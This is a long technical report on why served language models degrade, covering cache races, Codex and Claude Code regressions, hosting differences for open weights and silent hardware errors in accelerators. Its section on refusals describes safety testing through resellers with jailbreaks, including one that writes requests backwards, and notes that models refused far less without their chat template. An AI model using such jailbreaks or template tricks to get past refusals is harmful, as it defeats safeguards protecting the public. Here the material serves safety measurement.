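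### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a model read, edit and run a user's code. After OpenAI launched the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025, a growing number of users complained that Codex had got worse. OpenAI's staff had not noticed this in their own use, and the main product statistics looked normal. The Codex team assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes what they found.

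The team began by reducing the number of configurations. It moved all internal use of Codex to the setup that customers had, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some or all users) and started removing another 80. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test. A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had served it, and they sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

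Anthropic's routing error earlier that year had shown that one type of server can give worse answers than another under the same model name. To check for this, OpenAI ran its evaluations separately on each type of hardware, and some of the older hardware did slightly worse. The team also built statistical models that predicted how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on hardware, cluster, time of day, customer plan and other features. These gave some support to the same conclusion, so OpenAI took the older hardware out of service. Tibo does not say how large the difference was or what caused it. The cause could have been the chips or the software written for them.

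The team found a clearer fault in constrained decoding, where a bug produced token sequences unlike the ones the model normally handles. Some replies changed language mid-sentence, including an explanation that began in English and ended in Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a test of 500 sessions would have had at least a 28% chance of missing it.

Codex can also lose context by design. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, the software has the model summarise it, clears it and continues from the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. Its tests confirmed that results got worse as a session went through more compactions, and a rising share of sessions used them. The team changed the code to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that encourages shorter conversations. The model loses anything the summary omits, which could include a user's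 instruction not to touch certain files, but OpenAI reported no test of that.

Engineers ruled out many suspected causes. They reviewed over 100 changes to the API layer and compared the raw tokens that different versions had sent to the model over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools, and concluded that these had no effect. Web search and two months of prompt changes had not made Codex worse either. The team found no single large cause, and attributed the complaints to a combination of small faults and changes in how people used the product. Its evidence covers only how well and how fast Codex works, not refusals or other safety behaviour.

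### How a request reads the wrong cache

During decode, the model can access the earlier conversation only through the KV cache. The server keeps the cache in fixed-size pages (the blocks of the first section) scattered across GPU memory, and a table for each request lists its pages in order. When a request ends, the server frees its pages and reuses them for other requests.

This works only if every read and write happens in the right order. Suppose request A is using page 7 when the user cancels the request. The server frees the page and gives it to request B. If a delayed write for A then arrives, it replaces part of B's context with part of A's. Engineers call this a race, because the result depends on which operation finishes first. In another kind of race, B reads page 7 before its own data has arrived. B's table can also still point to page 7 after the server has given that page to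 another request.

In all these cases the tokens of B's conversation are correct and a log of the prompt looks normal, but the model works from keys and values that belong to other text. The usual symptom is nonsense, which users notice. Damage to a page that held the operator's system message would be worse, because the model might then write a fluent reply without the operator's restrictions. A stale page could also let one user's conversation influence another user's answer. None of the companies discussed here has published a measurement of either risk.

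Servers now move pages often, which creates more chances for error. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes a design in which the server copies each completed page of a reusable prompt to CPU memory while the GPU continues to use it. If GPU memory runs short, another request can take over the page's slot once the copy is queued, even before it has finished. This is safe as long as the GPU copies the page before overwriting the slot. If it overwrote the slot first, the CPU would store the wrong data, and later requests that began with the same text could all reuse it.

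### Garbled output from GLM-5

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, ran into both kinds of race condition in 2026. Developers using GLM-5 for long coding tasks had reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters, but the company could not reproduce these faults in its standard test environment. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of Z.ai's own post, engineers reproduced them only when they simulated the live service, changed the ratio of prefill to decode machines, and raised the load. The faults then appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

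Z.ai found the bad replies automatically by tracking speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses at once, accepting those that fit its own predictions. The main model accepted very few guesses when the cache held the wrong data and the output was garbled. It accepted nearly all of them when it fell into repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Z.ai's servers now stop a reply if the acceptance rate rises above 96%, or if the average accepted length falls below 1.4 tokens once the reply is longer than 128 tokens.

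The main fault was a late write, like the one to page 7. Z.ai runs prefill and decode on separate machines, and the prefill machine writes its results directly into the decode machine's memory. When a request ended early, the decode machine could give that memory to a new request before the old write arrived. Under the fix, the decode machine reuses the memory only after the prefill machine confirms that no write has started or that every write has finished.

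The other fault occurred when the server loaded some cached pages back into GPU memory while the model was already computing. Nothing guaranteed that the data had arrived before the model used it, so Z.ai added a wait at that point. A traeai summary of a Chinese news article on the same post also attributes the anomalies to these two faults.

The reported rates are hard to reconcile. The first fix supposedly cut anomalies from over 0.001% of requests to below 0.0003%, but 3 to 5 in 10,000 is at least 0.03%. The engineers may have pushed the load in their experiment far above normal, or the summary may have copied a figure wrongly. Z.ai handles hundreds of millions of coding calls a day, and a rate of 0.0003% still means 300 bad replies per 100 million calls.

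These figures count visibly broken output. There are no figures for refusals. Z.ai's monitor would be poor at detecting changes in refusals, because a fluent answer that the model wrote without its system message could still have an ordinary acceptance rate.

### Cloudflare's integrity checks

Cloudflare tries to catch cache errors before they affect the generated text. It says that quantization lets hundreds of requests share one GPU's memory, and that at its traffic volume even a one-in-a-billion error would happen regularly.

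Each page in the server's cache has a tag that changes whenever the server reallocates the page. The server also records which pages each request should use and what their tags should be. Suppose request B's record lists page 7 with tag 12, but the server has since given page 7 to another request, so the tag is now 13. The server compares the tags before the decode step reads the cache, finds the mismatch, and aborts B so that it doesn't use the wrong data.

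Cloudflare measured how much the check slowed a mid-sized production model with two prefill and two decode machines, using prompts of 8,192 tokens and replies of 1,000. With one to eight simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 0.38% to 0.79%, and 95th-percentile latency rose by 0.42% to 0.80%. The check runs as a separate step for the whole batch because building it into the attention kernel would have introduced a new race between groups of GPU threads. Operators switch the check on for each deployment, and Cloudflare hopes eventually to leave it on everywhere.

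The check seems well worth its overhead, but it covers only part of the problem because it compares the ownership of pages and doesn't verify their contents. In Z.ai's main fault, page 7 would already have belonged to B, with the right tag, when A's late write arrived, so a check of this kind would probably have passed. It would also pass a page that belongs to the right request but hasn't finished loading. Preventing these faults requires synchronization like Z.ai's. Cloudflare has not published how many mismatches the check has caught, or tested whether such errors affect refusals.

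### Claude Code with a sound inference layer

The three Claude Code changes of March and April 2026, listed in the previous section, caused similar complaints although the servers were working correctly. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium after its tests showed slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Users disliked the tradeoff, but most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company restored the old default on April 7.

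The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning looked most like a cache fault. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the cached data had expired and the server had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic meant to reduce this processing by deleting old reasoning once, but the software deleted reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices.

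In Claude Code the reasoning was missing from the request, so a log of the tokens sent to the model would show the fault. A damaged KV cache could produce the same symptoms, but the log would be correct because only the stored numbers are wrong.

The bug still took over a week to confirm. It had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with all the relevant repositories, but missed it when using Opus 4.6.

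Outsiders could see some of the effects in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic has not confirmed everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Some users also objected that Claude Code passes tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and shows this only in its detailed logs.

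Anthropic's results again concern coding quality. Less reasoning, missing reasoning and a limit on reply length could each plausibly affect how a model handles a harmful request. Anthropic's account includes no safety tests, so the direction of any effect is unknown.

### The same open weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can serve them with its own software. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). Li, He and colleagues studied 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). The hosts mostly charged similar prices for a given model but differed in speed, context length and how they reported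 errors. When a request failed, some signalled success and returned an empty reply, which a careless safety test could score as harmless. Several of the researchers work for a company whose service routes requests between hosts, so they have a commercial interest in such differences. The study did not test the quality or safety of the output.

A host can serve a model badly even with the correct weights, as happened with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot designed it for tasks that involve tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding program to do something, such as run a search. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's own service on 4,000 test requests, using the standard vLLM software. The vLLM server made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service.

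Most of the problems were in the chat template. For security, vLLM passes only the options that the template function explicitly declares. Kimi's function accepted the option that opens the assistant's turn but didn't declare it, so vLLM silently dropped it. The model then often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also turned empty messages into a small data structure, which the template printed into the prompt as stray code. The parser, which extracts tool calls from the reply, had a separate fault. It could only read labels like "functions.search:2", so when the model wrote "search:2", it failed and discarded the whole call.

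After repairs to the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. In both runs, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests finished, so a monitor that counted only failed requests would have shown no difference.

The repaired server still produced over 300 invalid tool calls, in part because the model sometimes called tools that an earlier turn had mentioned but the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet provide for this purpose. An operator who withdraws a risky tool mid-conversation might rely on that protection without knowing that it comes from the host rather than the model. Without it, the program that receives the call can still reject it.

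Moonshot now checks other companies' hosts. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compared each host's tool calls with those of Moonshot's service on 4,000 requests. Let P be the share of the host's tool-calling replies where Moonshot's service also called a tool, and R the share of Moonshot's where the host did. The agreement score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Sampling is random, so repeated runs of the K2 0905 model on Moonshot's own service showed only about 84% agreement, and Moonshot accepted anything above 80%. Moonshot also counted how many calls had the required format.

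| Host of K2 0905 | Agreement with Moonshot (F1) | Tool calls made | Calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Together's copy called tools at about the right times but often in the wrong format. Three other hosts scored between 72% and 73% on format, close to the 73% and 76% of plain SGLang and vLLM. This suggests that these hosts didn't enforce the format, and it isn't evidence of damaged weights. Groq's calls were all valid, but its decisions about when to call a tool differed too much from Moonshot's. The template, number format or sampling settings could be the cause, but the scores can't distinguish between them.

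Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The new checks first confirm that a host enforces such limits, then test image reading, tool calls, coding and long maths problems, which expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the checks tests refusals, so a host could pass them all and still answer harmful requests that Moonshot's service refuses.

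### Refusals across templates and hosts

The few studies that measured safety suggest that these differences can matter a great deal. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) gave 75 biology prompts of several risk levels to Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. The model refused 65 of them with the proper chat template and none without it. Leaving out the template is the same kind of mistake that made Kimi lose tool calls. The 75 responses without the template weren't necessarily all dangerous, since some of the prompts were benign and a model without its template may ramble instead of answering.

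Hosted services can also add their own refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates on identical biological research prompts differed by up to 94.5 percentage points between models, and the high rates were concentrated in Anthropic's API. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code, which is consistent with a few standard responses applied to many prompts. The paper therefore attributes the effect more to how users access the model than to its weights. However, the comparison involves different models, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the access route from that of the weights.

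Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They sent harmful requests through three resellers and the official APIs, using four jailbreak methods, and had a judge score how harmful the replies were. With a method that writes the request backwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API but about 0.67 through each reseller. Under a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller (0.04) than through the official API (0.02), but with 100 prompts a difference that small could easily be chance.

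Gemini may have scored lower because it was less able to help, so the lower scores don't show that it was safer. Through the same resellers, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. In 11 of 24 cases, the researchers' identification test pointed to a different model from the one advertised, which suggests that some resellers substitute cheaper models. But the test identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, so substitution is not the obvious explanation for its drop. A shared supplier or a changed setting might account for it, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

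They found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. Anyone who measured Gemini's resistance to that jailbreak through one of the three they tested would have concluded that the model was safer than it is.

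## How often accelerators compute wrongly, and how operators find them

The faults in the previous sections came from software or settings. Even when both are right, the hardware can compute a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). About one data-centre chip in a thousand seems to do this at some point in its life. Almost all the evidence comes from ordinary processors and from training, so any figure for inference is an extrapolation.

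### Soft errors, escaped defects and wear

A soft error is a one-off fault that does no lasting damage, so the next calculation on the same circuit is correct. In the early 2010s, engineers saw radiation, ageing and unstable supply voltage as the main threats to reliable computing, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's data centres. Chip makers have since developed good defences against all three. Meta (2025) puts soft errors at about one fault per million devices, and silent data corruption (SDC) at about one per thousand. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also says one-off faults are a relatively rare cause of SDC on Earth, though radiation could matter more for data centres in space.

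Most of the difference comes from manufacturing defects. Factories test every chip, but they can rarely spend more than several minutes on each, and some defects cause errors only at a particular voltage, temperature or clock speed. A defective chip that passes its factory tests is called a test escape.

Some chips compute correctly when new but start making errors later. Mitra and colleagues call these early-life failures, because they usually happen long before the end of the chip's expected life, and also count them as test escapes. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, instead blame wear from heavy use. A test before deployment cannot catch a fault that has not yet developed, so operators have to keep testing chips in service.

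### What error-correcting memory misses

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The simplest check is a parity bit, which makes the total number of ones even. The data 1011 has three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If any one of the five bits later flips, the number of ones becomes odd, which reveals the error. Error-correcting codes (ECC) use several check bits that cover different groups of data bits, so the pattern of failed checks shows which bit to flip back. A common version corrects one wrong bit and detects two. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* proposes stronger codes for GPU memory, where several bits can flip together.

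These codes can show only whether data has changed since the chip stored it. Suppose a faulty multiplier calculates 3 × 4 as 13. The memory adds correct check bits to 13, and every later check confirms that the 13 is unchanged. To catch the mistake, the chip would have to check the arithmetic itself. Mitra and colleagues note that duplicating a circuit for this purpose more than doubles its area and energy use, so manufacturers leave some circuits unprotected. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* says that ECC protects on-chip memory and parity checks protect networks, but that not every hardware block has such protection. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates faults in individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, also identifies unprotected logic as a source of SDC.

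ECC error counts are also a poor warning sign. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) studied defective GPUs at ByteDance and found no correlation between these counts and wrong results. The GPUs' clock speeds and temperatures looked normal. Occasionally, ECC misses a fault in the memory itself. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a GPU that flipped one bit of a stored number without triggering ECC.

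### How many chips are defective

Meta and Google drew wide attention to the problem in 2021. Meta traced missing rows in a data-processing program's output to a single wrong computation, and Google published *Cores that don't count*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Outsmarting Silent Data Corruption In AI Processors With Two-Stage Detection* puts the two companies' estimates at roughly one affected machine in a thousand, and gives a more exact figure from Alibaba of 361 defective processors per million. Wang, Zhang and Wei (2023) studied the Alibaba processors and proposed testing first for the most reproducible faults and controlling temperature to suppress the less reproducible ones.

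Google's 2025 study gives the most detailed figures. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million turn out to be defective over their lifetime, whatever the type of chip. The industry expects 100 to 500. The estimate comes from the number of chips that vendors replaced, and it excludes design bugs and some other causes. Many of these chips crash or hang, which at least makes the failure visible. Further tests suggest that about 1,000 per million cause SDC. The rate varies widely across Google's 11 computing platforms:

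| Platform generation | SDC-causing chips per million, for each platform |
|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 318; 1,175; 653 |
| 2 | 1,097; 794; 1,605 |
| 3 | 1,096; 495; 345; 1,857 |
| 4 (newest) | 625 |

Newer generations show no clear improvement, although manufacturers now test more. The platforms are hard to compare because defects in the older ones have had more time to appear and Google's tests have improved over the years. A low figure can also mean that the tests for that platform are still immature. Mitra and colleagues therefore treat all the figures as lower bounds.

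They also report how Google found the defective machines on one widely used platform. These figures include every kind of defect, and each row counts only machines that the methods in the rows above had missed.

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any real work | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during service, with the machine running or offline | 29% | 1,099 |
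| Crash records and other warning signs | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software services | 10% | 393 |

88% of the defective machines were already in service when Google found them, and some had probably been doing real work with a defective chip.

Operators can search crash records for crashes that cluster on a single processor core. Google may flag a core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with at least five crashes in 30 days, occurring in at least three different places in the code. A software bug would normally affect several cores and crash in the same place each time. Later tests confirmed that over 70% of the flagged cores caused silent data corruption, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. But the method works only when a defect also causes crashes. Chips that return wrong numbers without crashing are much harder to find, and Google's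 totals may undercount them.

Manufacturers often can't explain why a chip is defective. Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, choosing the ones that seem most worth studying. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of these chips. Another 29% failed tests they had passed before, which suggests that the fault developed after the first tests. Because Google did not pick the chips at random, the 29% may not hold for defective chips in general.

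### Defective GPUs in ByteDance's training clusters

Two ByteDance studies from July 2026 look specifically at GPUs that train language models. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed SDC. Thirteen had disrupted a training job, and the other ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads.

Engineers usually suspect software first. In one case, they restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected hardware and took the machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

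A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after around a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late faults to wear, and the GPU vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Error rates usually rise once a fault has appeared, which supports this explanation. However, the timing alone is weak evidence, because a GPU that rarely makes errors could have been defective from the start and gone unnoticed for a year. The sample is also small, since only about nine of the 23 GPUs had late faults.

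When engineers repeated the workload that had exposed a fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while others did so in as few as one in 100 million replays. Errors also depended on the number format. Four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication failed in FP32, FP64 or both, but were correct in BF16 and FP16, so all four would have passed a BF16 multiplication test. In another test, one GPU gave wrong results only when its FP32 inputs fell within certain ranges.

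Lei and colleagues built a system called Aegis that checks calculations while a model trains. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss value. Of the 18 incidents, 13 occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had begun removing the faulty GPUs.

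The engineers could reproduce each of the 18 incidents on the GPU where it occurred, so none was a soft error. This fits Meta's view that permanent defects are now the bigger problem. But the faults were intermittent. In one experiment, a faulty GPU trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but its memory fault returned a month later.

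### Stress tests and crash records

A stress test runs calculations with known answers on a chip. Meta uses two systems to run these tests. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside real work and covers the fleet in days. Frequent tests find faults sooner, but they can't include every combination of operation, number format and input value.

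This is a serious weakness for GPUs. In ByteDance's experience, synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on GPUs that they already knew to be defective:

| Method | Share of known defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a general stress test | 20% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
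| Watching for unusual training loss or gradients | 25% |
| Hardware Sentinel, which analyses software errors | 17.5% |
| SDCHunter, ByteDance's replay system | 100% |

Lei and colleagues also found that the vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines, although an earlier study had put the share at about 70%. They suggest that the faults that were easier to detect had already been screened out, because all eight machines had passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster. The share of faulty machines that a test catches therefore depends partly on which tests came before it.

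Hardware Sentinel did worst in this comparison, but Meta, which developed it, reports that it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. Different hardware may explain the conflict. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns of software errors on particular processor cores, and Meta uses it across many types of machine. The logs from ByteDance's GPUs contained nothing unusual until it was too late.

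### Replay on healthy hardware

Replay repeats the exact work that went wrong and compares the results with those from healthy chips. Zheng and colleagues' SDCHunter first divides the training cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It then compares short codes calculated from the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If the codes differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, a third set of machines repeats the work. Engineers can then remove the suspect group and restart training, usually within an hour. Afterwards, SDCHunter compares every layer in detail to find the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it.

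SDCHunter had helped to identify the defective GPUs it was tested on, so the 100% in the table doesn't account for any it had missed. When the researchers inserted errors into training, it caught 91% of them.

Replay works only if healthy chips give identical results. ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results, which changes the time per training step by less than 0.01%. Determinism slows inference far more than training (see the section on batching). To replay a suspicious reply, an operator would need batch-invariant kernels or a record of everything else in the batch. Otherwise, ordinary rounding differences could be mistaken for hardware faults.

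Replay also takes a lot of computing when errors are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU makes an error in one of every 10,000 steps, finding it with the standard replay method takes about as much computing as training three complete models. Recording every intermediate result is impractical too. Checks after each kernel added 684% to the running time, and detailed monitoring made the errors less frequent on two GPUs, probably because it changed the timing of the operations.

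### Matrix checksums and the low-precision problem

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Let A and B be matrices and let 1 stand for a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up each row. Then

(AB)1 = A(B1)

The left side multiplies the matrices first and then adds up the rows of the result. The right side adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies A by that single column. For example, take

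A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Their product is [19 22; 43 50], whose rows add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and A times that column also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip calculated the last entry of the product as 54, its row would add up to 97 instead of 93, and the mismatch would reveal an error in the second row.

The check takes little computation because the right side avoids the full multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ individual multiplications, while computing A(B1) takes only n². With 4,096 rows, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 17 million. The check can miss an error if two mistakes in the same row cancel out.

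Rounding makes the row-sum check less reliable in BF16. Suppose a row of the product has 1,000 entries of around 300. BF16 can represent only even numbers in that range, so rounding changes each entry by up to 1. If the rounding errors are random, they typically add up to about 18 across the row, so the check couldn't reliably distinguish a hardware error of 10 from rounding. An alarm threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would miss that error, while a lower one would make the system constantly investigate healthy chips.

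Aegis avoids this problem by using the FP32 running totals that GPUs already keep during BF16 multiplication. It sums each row before the kernel rounds the entries to BF16. In the example, this would reduce the rounding error in the row total to less than 1, so the hardware error of 10 would stand out.

Lei and colleagues tested the idea by inserting errors of different sizes. FP32 checksums caught 98% of errors about as large as the usual FP32 discrepancy for that operation. BF16 checksums caught none of them, and reached a similar detection rate only when errors were about 10,000 times larger.

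After a mismatch, Aegis saves the suspicious row and a little other data, repeats the calculation during idle GPU time, and reports a fault only if the bits differ. Even a confirmed difference does not prove that the hardware is faulty, since one alarm came from a software bug that had overwritten memory.

Aegis also compares results that training computes twice. To save memory, the software discards some intermediate results and recomputes them later, and the two versions should match exactly. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and related warnings found the other six, but ByteDance applied the checksums to only a sample of operations to keep the slowdown small.

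### An estimate for 100,000 accelerators

Google's figures allow a rough estimate for a large fleet. If 1,000 chips per million cause SDC, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators will have about 100 of them. To measure how often such chips go wrong, Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of the running time. The median for known defective accelerators was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days for each chip. The median for defective CPUs in a separate set of tests was similar, at 820,000. If all 100 chips run constantly at the accelerator median, the expected number of wrong outputs per day is

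100 × 24 × 916,000 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 2.2

Other fleet data give rates of the same order of magnitude when scaled to 100,000 chips. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that had a hardware failure about every 2.8 hours. Silent data corruption (SDC) caused 1.4% of those failures.

| Evidence | What it counts | Scaled to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google's median for defective accelerators | Wrong outputs | 2.2 per day |
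| ByteDance's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | Confirmed incidents | 1.2 per day |
| Meta's run on 16,000 GPUs | Failures attributed to SDC | 0.8 per day |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the three rows count different things. One incident can involve many wrong numbers, Aegis checked only some operations, and Meta's figure leaves out unnoticed errors.

The estimate of 2.2 errors a day is probably too low because it uses a median. A fleet's total is the number of defective chips times their average error rate, and a few very bad chips can raise the average without affecting the median. Suppose 99 of the 100 defective chips each make an error once every 45 days and the last one makes an error every minute. The median is unchanged, but the total rises from 2.2 to about 1,440 errors a day.

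Google's paper doesn't give the average, but a simple model shows how much the spread could matter. If the logarithms of the error rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

average = median × exp(σ² / 2)

If one standard deviation corresponds to a tenfold difference in error rate, the average is 14 times the median and the fleet produces about 31 wrong outputs a day. If it corresponds to a hundredfold difference, the fleet produces about 89,000 a day. ByteDance's replay rates varied by a factor of 100 million, so a wide spread is realistic. But operators find and remove the worst chips fastest, which limits how much they add to the total.

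The count of 100 defective chips could be too high for any given day, because Google's rate covers a chip's whole lifetime and includes chips that operators catch before use or have already removed. It could also be too low, because tests miss some defects. The calculation assumes that the hours Google didn't check were like the hours it did check.

Even at these low rates, defective chips can serve a noticeable share of traffic, because a large model often runs on several chips at once. If each copy of the model uses eight chips and one chip in a thousand is defective, about 0.8% of copies include a defective chip. Some of a safety evaluation's prompts could easily run on these copies without revealing the defect. If the evaluation has 500 prompts that take 30 seconds each, the affected copies would handle about two minutes of the total running time. At Google's median rate, the chance of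 a wrong output in those two minutes is about 1 in 33,000.

### What is known about inference

There is much less evidence about hardware errors in inference. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors from Meta, points out that companies have published the share of defective CPUs but not how often programs in large fleets give corrupted results. Computer Architecture Today calls measuring the rate of silent data corruption "a contradiction in terms", since the errors that matter most go undetected.

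Meta's account discusses inference but gives no error rate. It warns that a persistent fault can affect thousands of users and that corrupted results can bypass privacy or integrity policies, but describes no case of this happening. According to Parthasarathy (2024), in *Computing's Hidden Menace*, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware standards, has had a team working on SDC since at least January 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* summarises a later white paper from the project, which also warns that faulty inference hardware could affect thousands of users an hour. The summary includes no measured rates and promotes a company's chip-monitoring products. The abstract for an Nvidia talk, @Scale's *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, calls the effect of SDC on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

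Data from training runs are therefore the best available guide, but inference could differ for several reasons. The two kinds of work use different kernels, matrix shapes and often number formats, and ByteDance's experience shows that a GPU can fail in one format and work perfectly in another. A GPU that passes in training might therefore fail when it serves a quantized model, or the reverse. Load also matters, because traffic to a public service rises and falls during the day, which changes the chips' temperature and power use, while a training job usually keeps them busy for weeks.

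Errors are also harder to notice in inference. During training, one wrong number can spread to thousands of GPUs and cause a jump in the loss, which alerts the engineers. Inference has no training loss to monitor, and a wrong result mostly affects requests on the same machine. If the text still reads well, the user has no reason to report it. A defective chip could therefore stay in service longer than it would in a training cluster.

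Only some of these detection methods carry over to inference. Matrix checksums should work, because inference uses the same kind of multiplication. But inference does not normally recompute intermediate results, so the comparison that found two thirds of ByteDance's incidents would not be available. Meta describes an alternative that records each neuron's normal range of outputs and checks for values outside it. The overhead is high, so Meta suggests checking only a sample of the traffic. This method would miss an error that leaves every value within its normal range.

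## What a hardware fault does to generated text

When an accelerator miscalculates a number, the model's reply usually stays the same. Some errors crash the program or turn the reply into gibberish, and a few produce fluent text that is wrong. These last errors matter most for safety, because readers have no reason to suspect the hardware.

### The path of one wrong number

Suppose a 30-layer model is processing the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" For the word "kill", layer 10 outputs a list of several thousand numbers, and a chip error makes one of them wrong.

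A small error may disappear at once because the kernel rounds it away. Normalization also dilutes small errors, because it divides every number in the list by the root mean square of the whole list. Take a list of 4,096 numbers, all equal to 1. If one becomes 2, the divisor rises by only 0.04% and the other numbers barely change. But if one becomes a million, the divisor rises to 15,625. The wrong number then shrinks to 64 and all the others to 0.00006, which erases nearly everything the list held about the word.

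An error that survives can spread through attention. Layer 11 computes the word's key and value from the damaged list and stores them in the KV cache, where attention can use them for every later token. An error in the last layer can't spread this way because no later layer uses its output, but it goes straight into the logits uncorrected. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, put faults into each of the 32 layers of a small Phi model. Its accuracy on one question set was 81.3% to 82.2% with the fault in one of the first 29 layers, and 80.2% to 80.4% with it in one of the last three.

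As with rounding errors, wrong logits change greedy output only if they give a different token the highest logit. If the top token stays the same, a one-off error has no further effect unless it also left wrong values in the KV cache.

Errors in stored numbers last longer. A wrong number in one user's cache can affect the rest of that conversation. A wrong number in a cached system message can affect every request that uses the message until the server drops that block from the cache. A wrong weight affects every request until the server reloads the model.

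### Why the position of the flipped bit matters

A BF16 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. An ordinary positive number has the value

(1 + F/128) × 2^(E − 127)

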